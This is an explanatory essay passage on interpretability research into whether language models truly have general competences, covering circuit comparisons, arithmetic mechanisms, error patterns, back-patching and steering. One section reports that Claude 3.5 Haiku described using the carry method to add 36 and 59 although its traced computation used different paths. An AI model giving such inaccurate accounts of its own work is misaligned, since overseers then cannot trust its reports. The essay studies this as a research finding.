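Even the measured overlap between circuits can depend on how the software breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to write the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The overlap between the two models' lists averaged 0.67, or eight heads in common. But many heads were tied, and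 the software chose among them in numerical order, which favoured the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head in common.

A high overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. Repeated searches in the same model gave circuits whose groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their tie-breaking rule, a random baseline, the kind of circuit they extracted and the threshold they used.

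Their more informative result came from disabling parts of the model. Some of their proofs need one rule, while others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q. The circuits for combined proofs contained components that the circuits for the single rules lacked. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, disabling these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The components evidently do something that only the combined proofs need, although their importance varies a lot between tasks.

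To claim that a model is competent, researchers need evidence that what it does on one kind of input also works on another. Transfer tests this directly, but the results can mislead. GPT-2's isolated circuit did well on sentences with extra repetitions because the ablation had removed the difficult part. Hanna and colleagues add that a circuit may score well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Failure is also ambiguous, because a circuit may lack something that was the same in all the original prompts, as the dose circuit might. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by intervening on the whole model while it processes the new inputs, as Sheng and Fu did.

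### Several explanations for the same network

Transfer tests can show that two circuits do the same job, but there may still be more than one correct description of how they do it. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every possible explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. Several interpretations also fitted a single circuit, and several algorithms passed the causal tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network. The number of acceptable explanations grew steeply with network size.

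This is no obstacle to establishing competence when one can run every input, as with a small Boolean function or addition modulo 113. It matters more for a language model, because nobody can list all its inputs. Two explanations may agree on every tested prompt but make different predictions about the next one, like the rival rules for how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects.

The circuits found in the copying experiment may differ because the search is unstable, because many small sets of connections are sufficient, or because the model has several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the first two explanations established and the third only possible. Independent pathways would be the biggest problem for an argument from inability.

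### Naming the quantity behind a claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers specify the estimand of each claim, meaning the exact quantity that would answer their question. In an activation patching study it is an average over some set of prompts P:

effect of S on P = average over the prompts in P of (normal score − score with S replaced)

The effect is defined relative to the set P, which for the dose circuit is the 300 sentences. The hospital wants to know the effect on the ward's own notes, and even a precise measurement on the 300 sentences doesn't provide that. Statisticians have worked out conditions under which a causal effect carries over from one population to another, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use them. The hospital's disposition claim is about how often the whole model raises the alarm on the ward's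 notes, so even the effect on those notes would be the wrong quantity for it. The hospital can measure how often the alarm is raised without replacing any component.

Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The weakest claim is that some internal activity correlates with a behaviour. A stronger claim is that changing the activity changes the behaviour on average across the tested prompts. The strongest is that, for a particular prompt, the output would have been different if the activity had been different.

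A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. It classified the claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the count includes claims whose authors meant something weaker and is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

To test a claim about a single case, researchers have to decide what to hold fixed. This is true even though they can run a network twice on the same prompt, with a component on and then off, which no doctor can do with a patient. For instance, whether GPT-2's name movers were necessary for an answer depends on whether researchers let the backup heads take over.

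### Circuit stability and generalization

If a model treats all versions of a task alike, its circuit should stay much the same from one version to the next. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed to use this as a sign of how well a model generalizes. Sun doesn't decide which connections are in the circuit. Instead, every connection gets a number:

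importance of a connection = average change in the score when that connection alone is ablated

Doing this for two versions of a task gives two rankings of all the connections. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, measures how similar the circuits are. A model is stable on a task if this correlation is high on average, with common versions counting for more than rare ones.

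Sun tried this on addition in Gemma-2 2B, using 64 versions of the task, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. At a correlation of 0.6, the versions fell into roughly five groups, with problems whose first number was longer grouped separately from those whose second number was longer. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so this separation is a reason to doubt that the model has fully learned addition. In some cases, swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

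Whether a model should use the same circuit across inputs depends on the task. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value, yet the small model phi-1.5 used a measurably different circuit for the bracketed expressions, and its performance dropped by 40%. When an expression contains both "not" and "and", brackets can change its value, so a different circuit is appropriate. Adding brackets to these expressions affected accuracy much less. We therefore need to know which versions of a task call for the same treatment before we can interpret a measure of circuit stability.

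These results show that differences between circuits go together with differences in accuracy in a few models and tasks. They don't yet show that stability could predict failures on untested inputs, which would be its main use in a safety argument. A more basic problem is that the measure compares circuits by their parts, so two circuits that run the same algorithm through different connections count as different. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is simpler and should generalize better. The copying experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the circuits in Pythia-1.4B had the least in common even though the model copied rare and common words almost equally well. But that experiment compared pruned circuits, while Sun's rankings don't require choosing which connections to keep, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

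### From one model to another

Companies replace their models every few months, so it also matters whether a finding about one model holds for the next. Firestone's retrained image networks already showed that we can't simply credit one network's ability to another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what could carry over. Components in two models might do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar region of the space of possible weights. Two components could match in some of these ways but not others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect another model to have a name mover at 9.9.

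Trott tested two of these possibilities on heads that attend to the previous word. The models were Pythia versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. In nearly all of them, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strength of this attention at each stage of training. This attention pattern appeared slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models.

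The heads' positions were much less regular. Even among the smallest models, which differed only in their random start, the heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the output, so heads with the same attention pattern may have different functions.

Trott argues that even if software could find the circuits in each new model automatically, researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other. For the hospital, automatic search would make it easier to find the dose circuit again after an update. But each new circuit would need its own transfer tests on the ward's notes, because the old results came from different weights.

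## Arithmetic and what wrong answers reveal

Studying mistakes, like comparing circuits, can show how general a mechanism is. A small child who says "goed" is unlikely to have copied it from adults, who say "went". The child is following the rule that "-ed" makes a past tense, which doesn't work for "go". "Walked" would be weaker evidence of the rule, because the child could have memorized it. A wrong answer can therefore show both that a speaker has a general rule and where that rule fails.

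### Bugs and slips

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system that tried to explain a pupil's arithmetic mistakes by finding the faulty procedure, or "bug", that produced them. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 84 − 31 right but answers 45 to both 52 − 17 and 63 − 28, which should each give 35. Someone who knows the bug can predict all three answers.

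In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required a bug to predict which problems a pupil would get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test. After analyzing thousands of pupils' work, they found that nearly all systematic errors came from small variations on the correct procedure. They suggested that a pupil who lacks a step gets stuck and improvises. For 205 − 8, a pupil who never learned to borrow from a zero might leave the zero unchanged and answer 207, or borrow from the hundreds instead and answer 107.

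Pupils also make slips, in which they do something they didn't intend. These resemble the false starts that Chomsky set aside as performance. Slips look more like noise than bugs do, since a bug is part of the pupil's procedure and recurs whenever the same situation does.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analyzed. Different procedures may also produce the same errors. Researchers cannot look inside a pupil to see which procedure the pupil is using, but they can do something close to that with a language model.

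### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main model, Llama3-8B, treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for any one of the four basic operations.

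Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for instance, when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

The neurons' contributions add up to the answer, though no single neuron produces it. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes those from 140 to 160, and a third promotes those that end in 8. The only result all three promote is 158, the right answer to 226 − 68. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

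They tested this account by removing heuristics. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they took problems the model had solved and used the numbers in each to work out which heuristics should apply. Disabling the neurons for those heuristics reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero.

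The account predicts fairly well which problems a damaged model will get wrong, but it is much worse at predicting the intact model's mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer heuristics to apply to the problems it got wrong, but more did. On average, the heuristics gave the right answer slightly less total support in those problems, but the difference is too small to be much help in deciding which sums to distrust. The account does not yet meet Brown and VanLehn's standard for a diagnosis, which requires predicting the wrong digits themselves.

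### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more structure in a nearly identical set of models. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In these models, the internal vector for a number a is close to a combination of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

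The first term places numbers along a straight line. Each value of T adds a circle on which numbers that differ by T share the same point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the vector for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Patching in an approximation built from the nine terms above raised it by up to 7.21, compared with up to 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

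Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circle with T = 10 turns six tenths of the way around, then nine tenths more, and stops at five tenths, the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle with T = 100 stops at 95 hundredths. In GPT-J, perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The account fits Llama3.1-8B less well, and they suspect this model uses other methods too.

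Representing numbers along a line would not be accurate enough to explain how well GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and added numbers along it. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of a wave with period 10 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

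### Why GPT-J is off by ten

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in another 27.9%. A teacher who saw a pupil answer 85 to 36 + 59 would assume the pupil had forgotten to carry the 1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was forgetting to carry. If it was, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference.

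The helix suggests a better explanation. Three of its four circles repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so 85 and 95 have the same position on each of them and differ only on the line and the largest circle. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

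GPT-J's errors were systematic, and their pattern showed that something in the model treats numbers 10 apart as similar. Ruling out the obvious explanation, a faulty version of the school method, required examining the model's internals.

### Two paths to 95

In a 2025 interpretability paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each stand for some property of the input or the model's state, and traced which features activated which others. To label the arithmetic features, they recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

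The model works out the size of the sum and its last digit separately:

| Path | Features along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "Add something ending in 9", then "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path can be off by several units without changing the answer. If its estimate were 89, however, the nearest such number would be 85, and the answer would be too low by exactly 10. GPT-J makes this kind of error, though it is a different model and may make it through a different mechanism.

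Neither path carries a 1. But when asked how it got 95, the model said it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the model's answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths. They explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. The model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, even when the answer is right.

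The model also uses the last-digit path to add numbers in text without a plus sign. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, so the feature does the same job in the citation as in a written sum.

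*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar finding by Feucht and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B. The model represents months on a circle with 12 positions, but it answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary addition.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

Reusing a mechanism can also cause mistakes. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. Their score was

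probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of all other years

where the second total includes the starting year itself. Over 10,000 sentences it averaged 81.7%. The circuit consists of several attention heads, which bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the perceptrons in layers 8 to 11, which raise the probability of later years. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly do so together.

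To test the circuit, the researchers ran it on the original sentences and the rest of the model on sentences in which the war began in year 01 of the century. The score was still 72.7%. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%.

The circuit also worked for other wordings. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17… and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. By the standards of the previous sections, this is good evidence of a general mechanism.

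Hanna and colleagues then tested the reverse case. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the missing number should be below 32, but GPT-2 used the same circuit and predicted numbers above 32. It made the same mistake with years BC, which count down. Yet on "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have been useful, the model relied on other components and repeated 32.

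GPT-2's mistake resembles "goed" because the model has a rule that works on examples it was not tuned to, and applies the rule where it doesn't belong. The error is evidence against the simplest kind of memorization, but also against competence at comparing dates, which includes knowing which date has to be later. An auxiliary factor can't explain the error, because the same components produce both the right and wrong answers.

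Finding a mechanism active in a new setting supports a claim of competence only if the mechanism also gives the right answers there. In GPT-2, the circuit was active on the reversed sentences, and this explained why the model was wrong. A hospital that found the dose circuit active on its own notes could take this as reassurance, even if the model's answers were wrong.

### Is a patchwork a competence?

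Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm, such as the column method that children learn. On a strict version of this view, a model is competent at addition only if it has one general procedure for all numbers, so the models described here would not be competent, however many sums they got right.

Millière and Rathkopf would object to reaching that verdict merely because the model's strategy differs from the human one. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that any substantial difference shows that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people. They judge a strategy by whether it is robust and general, so a table of memorized sums would still fall short.

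The two sides therefore agree that competence requires generality but disagree about whether a patchwork can have it. A patchwork evidently can have it for two-digit sums, since Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of them right. It would be odd to say the model can't add such numbers just because its method uses waves.

People also add partly from a memorized table, since few adults work out 6 + 9 from scratch. The column method works for numbers of any length because it uses the same small table in every column and passes any carry to the next. Researchers can test whether a language model has an equivalent method by giving it longer numbers.

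### What each view predicts for longer numbers

If a model has only a patchwork of rules for familiar numbers, its accuracy should fall as the numbers get longer. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can't help estimate the size of a 20-digit sum. The errors should also depend on factors irrelevant to addition, such as how the tokenizer splits the digits. If the model's unusual method is general, it should keep working on longer numbers, apart from occasional errors.

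Slips add up, so lower accuracy on longer numbers doesn't decide between the two views. Suppose that a model has a fixed probability p of slipping at each difficult step. For a sum with n such steps,

probability of a right answer = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

On a problem with 15 difficult steps, a model with a 1% chance of error at each step is 86% accurate, and one with a 5% chance is 46% accurate. The kinds of errors a model makes are more informative than its accuracy.

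A model that writes its answer from left to right also has to anticipate carries before it has written the columns that produce them. People avoid this problem by starting from the right. For example, 447 + 552 is 999, but 448 + 552 is 1,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer.

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested seven systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the systems 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every system except one that could run computer code, and most made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. The systems are from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the error rates may be out of date.

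Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 when a column sums to 9, or fails to carry when a column sums to 10.

Misalignments look like bugs caused by how numbers are split into tokens, which has nothing to do with addition. GPT-5, which mostly made this kind of error, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so numbers of any other length end with a shorter token.

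Close carry errors, which were most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, look more like slips. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and compared each model's first error with the formula above. The fit was often close, as if the models had an independent chance of error at each close carry. But errors weren't equally likely in every column. A mechanism that estimates whether a carry is coming would be least reliable near the boundary between 9 and 10, whereas someone who adds column by column has no special reason to confuse the two. Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

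*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds a result that is hard to reconcile with the column method. Three versions of a model, taken from different stages of training, were most accurate (96.8–100%) on sums in which a carry runs through every column, such as 6,789 + 3,211, and least accurate (65.6–73.8%) on sums whose digits suggested a long run of carries that didn't occur. A pupil who works through the columns should find the first kind at least as hard.

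The strict view predicts these errors better. The errors are evidence that the models lack a method that reliably adds numbers of any length in one go, whatever we call the method they do have. But the models are still competent at short sums, and their failure to generalize counts against them here, not their difference from the human method.

Transformers can learn something closer to the column method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply with a space before each digit of the answer, and came to represent the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large language models lack such a systematic carry because their training data never made one necessary.

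### With written working

Letting a model write intermediate steps is like giving a person a pencil. If the model has learned the column method but can't complete it in one pass, writing out the steps should help.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy changes with problem length. The formula assumes that a model uses the same effective procedure at every length. On ordinary addition, it fitted the results of DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but not those of Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The paper's explanation is that Gemini Pro may switch between algorithms at different lengths. When the models were instead prompted to split each number into digits and write out every step of a set procedure, the formula fitted all three.

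This supports the explanation, and it is evidence that Gemini Pro can follow a method it is given. But it isn't a fair test of whether Gemini Pro already knew how to add long numbers, because the prompt supplied the procedure and deliberately avoided the word "addition".

Letting a model reason before it answers is a fairer test, but small models can still fail it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, a 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model could reason in writing and got 15% of 15-digit sums right, but none of the 20-digit ones. In 19 of the 20 attempts at 20-digit sums, it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving a final answer, so those attempts don't show how it would have done with a higher limit.

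In the main part of the experiment, an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of this model and a smaller one. The edited models made no mistakes in tests of 100 sums at each length up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. A model of this size can evidently hold a method that works on sums much longer than those used to build it. But the agent supplied that method, so the result isn't evidence of the original model's competence.

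Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code was the most reliable system in Bie and colleagues' tests. It usually wrote a short program and copied out the result. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the answer. Because the program does the adding, these results aren't evidence of the model's own competence at addition. A hospital that needs correct totals would need to know about the model's disposition, meaning whether it runs the program every time and copies the result correctly.

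## Wrong answers corrected from inside the model

The AI agent that wrote an addition mechanism into Qwen's weights gave the model a method it lacked. Other researchers have corrected wrong answers with much smaller changes, such as moving a single vector or redirecting four attention heads. These corrections may show that the model had the ability all along and that something was blocking it. That depends on what the change adds, and on how far from normal use we are willing to go when we ask what a model can do.

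### Two facts in one question

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and Lennon the bridge entity. Models often get both hops right separately but fail to combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 such chains. Together the models missed one of 120 single-hop questions, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly. They often gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

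In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from the database Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if "The spouse of Imagine is" was enough to produce "Yoko Ono". For each model, they collected 202 to 595 questions that it got wrong despite answering both single hops correctly.

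To find out which entity a vector stood for, the team inserted it into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model describe it. Vectors from the word "Imagine" produced the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, mostly when they came from early layers. The final answer appeared at the last word of the question, usually in later layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, both steps came later when the model failed:

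| Average layer of first appearance, Llama 3 8B | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the end of the first hop | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Final answer, at the end of the question | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of the layers. Information passes through each layer once, and different layers store different facts. If the model identifies Lennon only at layer 12, it has to retrieve his wife's name from later layers, which may not store it even if an earlier layer does.

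The evidence for this delay is uneven, since two of the six models identified the bridge entity slightly earlier in their failures than in their successes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also reports that the final answer often becomes readable no later than the bridge entity, which is hard to reconcile with a second lookup that starts only after the first has finished. However, the model doesn't necessarily use information that researchers can read from a vector.

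Failures like these have become less common in larger models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any reasoning, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

### Copying a later state back

If the bridge entity arrives too late, sending it back through the earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They run the question and record the vector at one word in a later layer s. Then they run the same question again, but put that vector in the same position at an earlier layer t:

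state at layer t in the new run = state at layer s in the old run, with t < s

The model then continues as usual. In effect, it runs some of its layers twice, with no new weights and no outside information about the answer.

When the team copied the vector at the end of the first hop, 32–66% of the failures became right answers, depending on the model. At the last word of the question, the range was 36–62%. But a failure counted as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Suppose that each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of hitting the right answer by luck. Then

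probability of at least one success = 1 − 0.998<sup>496</sup> ≈ 63%

This shows that the count needs a control, but it doesn't estimate how many repairs happened by chance, because the pairs are not really independent. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody can tell in advance which pair will work.

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) supplies such a control by copying in the state from a different question with a different answer. The experiment sampled 78 pairs of layers, picked the best two, and tested those again:

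| Advantage over the control, in percentage points | Layer 16 to 13 | Layer 19 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used to pick the pairs | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | 8.6 | −1.0 |

At least one pair beat the control in every run, but it wasn't always the same pair. The control scored between 29% and 36% in the first two runs, so a success rate means little unless it is compared with the control's. Sending a state back may well help, but by much less than "up to 66%" suggests, and the effect is too small and unstable to establish where the model looks up the second fact.

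If Biran and colleagues' explanation is right anyway, the model fails because it runs out of layers. Millière and Rathkopf count limits on computation as auxiliary factors, and this looks like one. But their causal criterion suggests that it isn't, because the later layers that lack the fact in a failure are roughly the ones that supply the answer in a success. On this account, the model has the two facts and a way of combining facts, but it can't combine every pair it has, which would be a limited competence like GPT-2's with repeated names.

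### Pointing heads at the wrong colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repaired a failure by borrowing from a circuit that already worked. They showed GPT-2 medium one solved example, then gave it a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asked for the colour of one object. The model always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one on only 49.6% of 1,000 questions.

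The circuit for this task shares 25 of its 32 most important heads with the indirect-object circuit in the same model. Circuits in this model don't always overlap this much, since only 4 of the 18 components in its greater-than circuit also belong to the colour circuit. The colour and indirect-object circuits differ mainly in the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task. In the colour task, these heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal.

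So the researchers intervened on three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, forcing them to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

This is good evidence that the later part of the circuit does the same job in both tasks, though *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) rightly adds that one should not presume such reuse in other settings. But the repair is almost no evidence about whether GPT-2 can work out the colour of the pencil. The researchers had to know the answer to point the heads at the other two colours, and ruling out two of the three options leaves only the correct one.

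Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't available yet when the inhibition heads run. The heads that gather this information are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If they are right, the failure resembles the one Biran and colleagues describe for two-hop questions, and running those layers a second time would be a fairer test than setting the heads' attention by hand.

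### Recognizing an answer and producing it

It is also possible to look for a hidden ability without changing the model's activity at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode facts that they fail to state. They measured knowledge by comparing right answers with wrong ones:

knowledge of a fact = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

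An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's hidden states, and here it came from a linear classifier. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, asking for "True" did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

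The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. The classifier beat every external score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one.

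The knowledge probably came from the model, not the classifier. The classifier had trained on other facts, so it could not have memorized these answers. Its examples of right answers were ones that the model had given as its first choice, so if it had only learned to favour likely answers, it would have ranked the missing ones low.

A stronger objection is that the researchers supplied the correct answers that the model hadn't produced. The model's normal answers were right 21.2% of the time. When the classifier chose among 1,000 answers that the model had produced, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. With the missing answers added to the list, it reached 32.0%, so most of the gain depended on the researchers supplying the answer. This supports the claim that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, much as people can recognize a name they can't recall. It doesn't show that the model could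 have recalled the missing answers, or that it uses the information the classifier found.

### Steering a base model to reason

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers make these "thinking models" by training a base model further. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement from this training they could reproduce by steering the base model.

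They first sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the internal activity behind them. The kinds correspond to behaviours such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each, they trained a direction that would make the base model behave in that way. Then they let the base model solve mathematics problems while the thinking model ran alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activity determined which direction to add. The measure was

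gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (thinking model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On a set of school mathematics problems, steering raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. On harder problems, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with the thinking model's 95.8%. Across four pairs in which the thinking model had learned by reinforcement (from rewards for its own attempts), steering recovered about 76% of the gap while changing only about 5–12% of the tokens. In four pairs whose thinking models had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure could also mean that their steering directions weren't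 good enough.

The team tested one small and one large pair with parts of the method replaced by chance:

| Steering method | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% in both models |
| Random choice among the trained directions | 20–28% |
| Random directions of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Trained directions at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The directions therefore matter, and a handful of them can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base models could probably already check a result or set a subgoal. But in the steered system, a thinking model chose when to take each step. Hymes thought that knowing a language includes knowing when to speak. If being able to solve a problem likewise includes knowing when to check one's work, then the base models lacked part of the ability and the thinking model supplied it.

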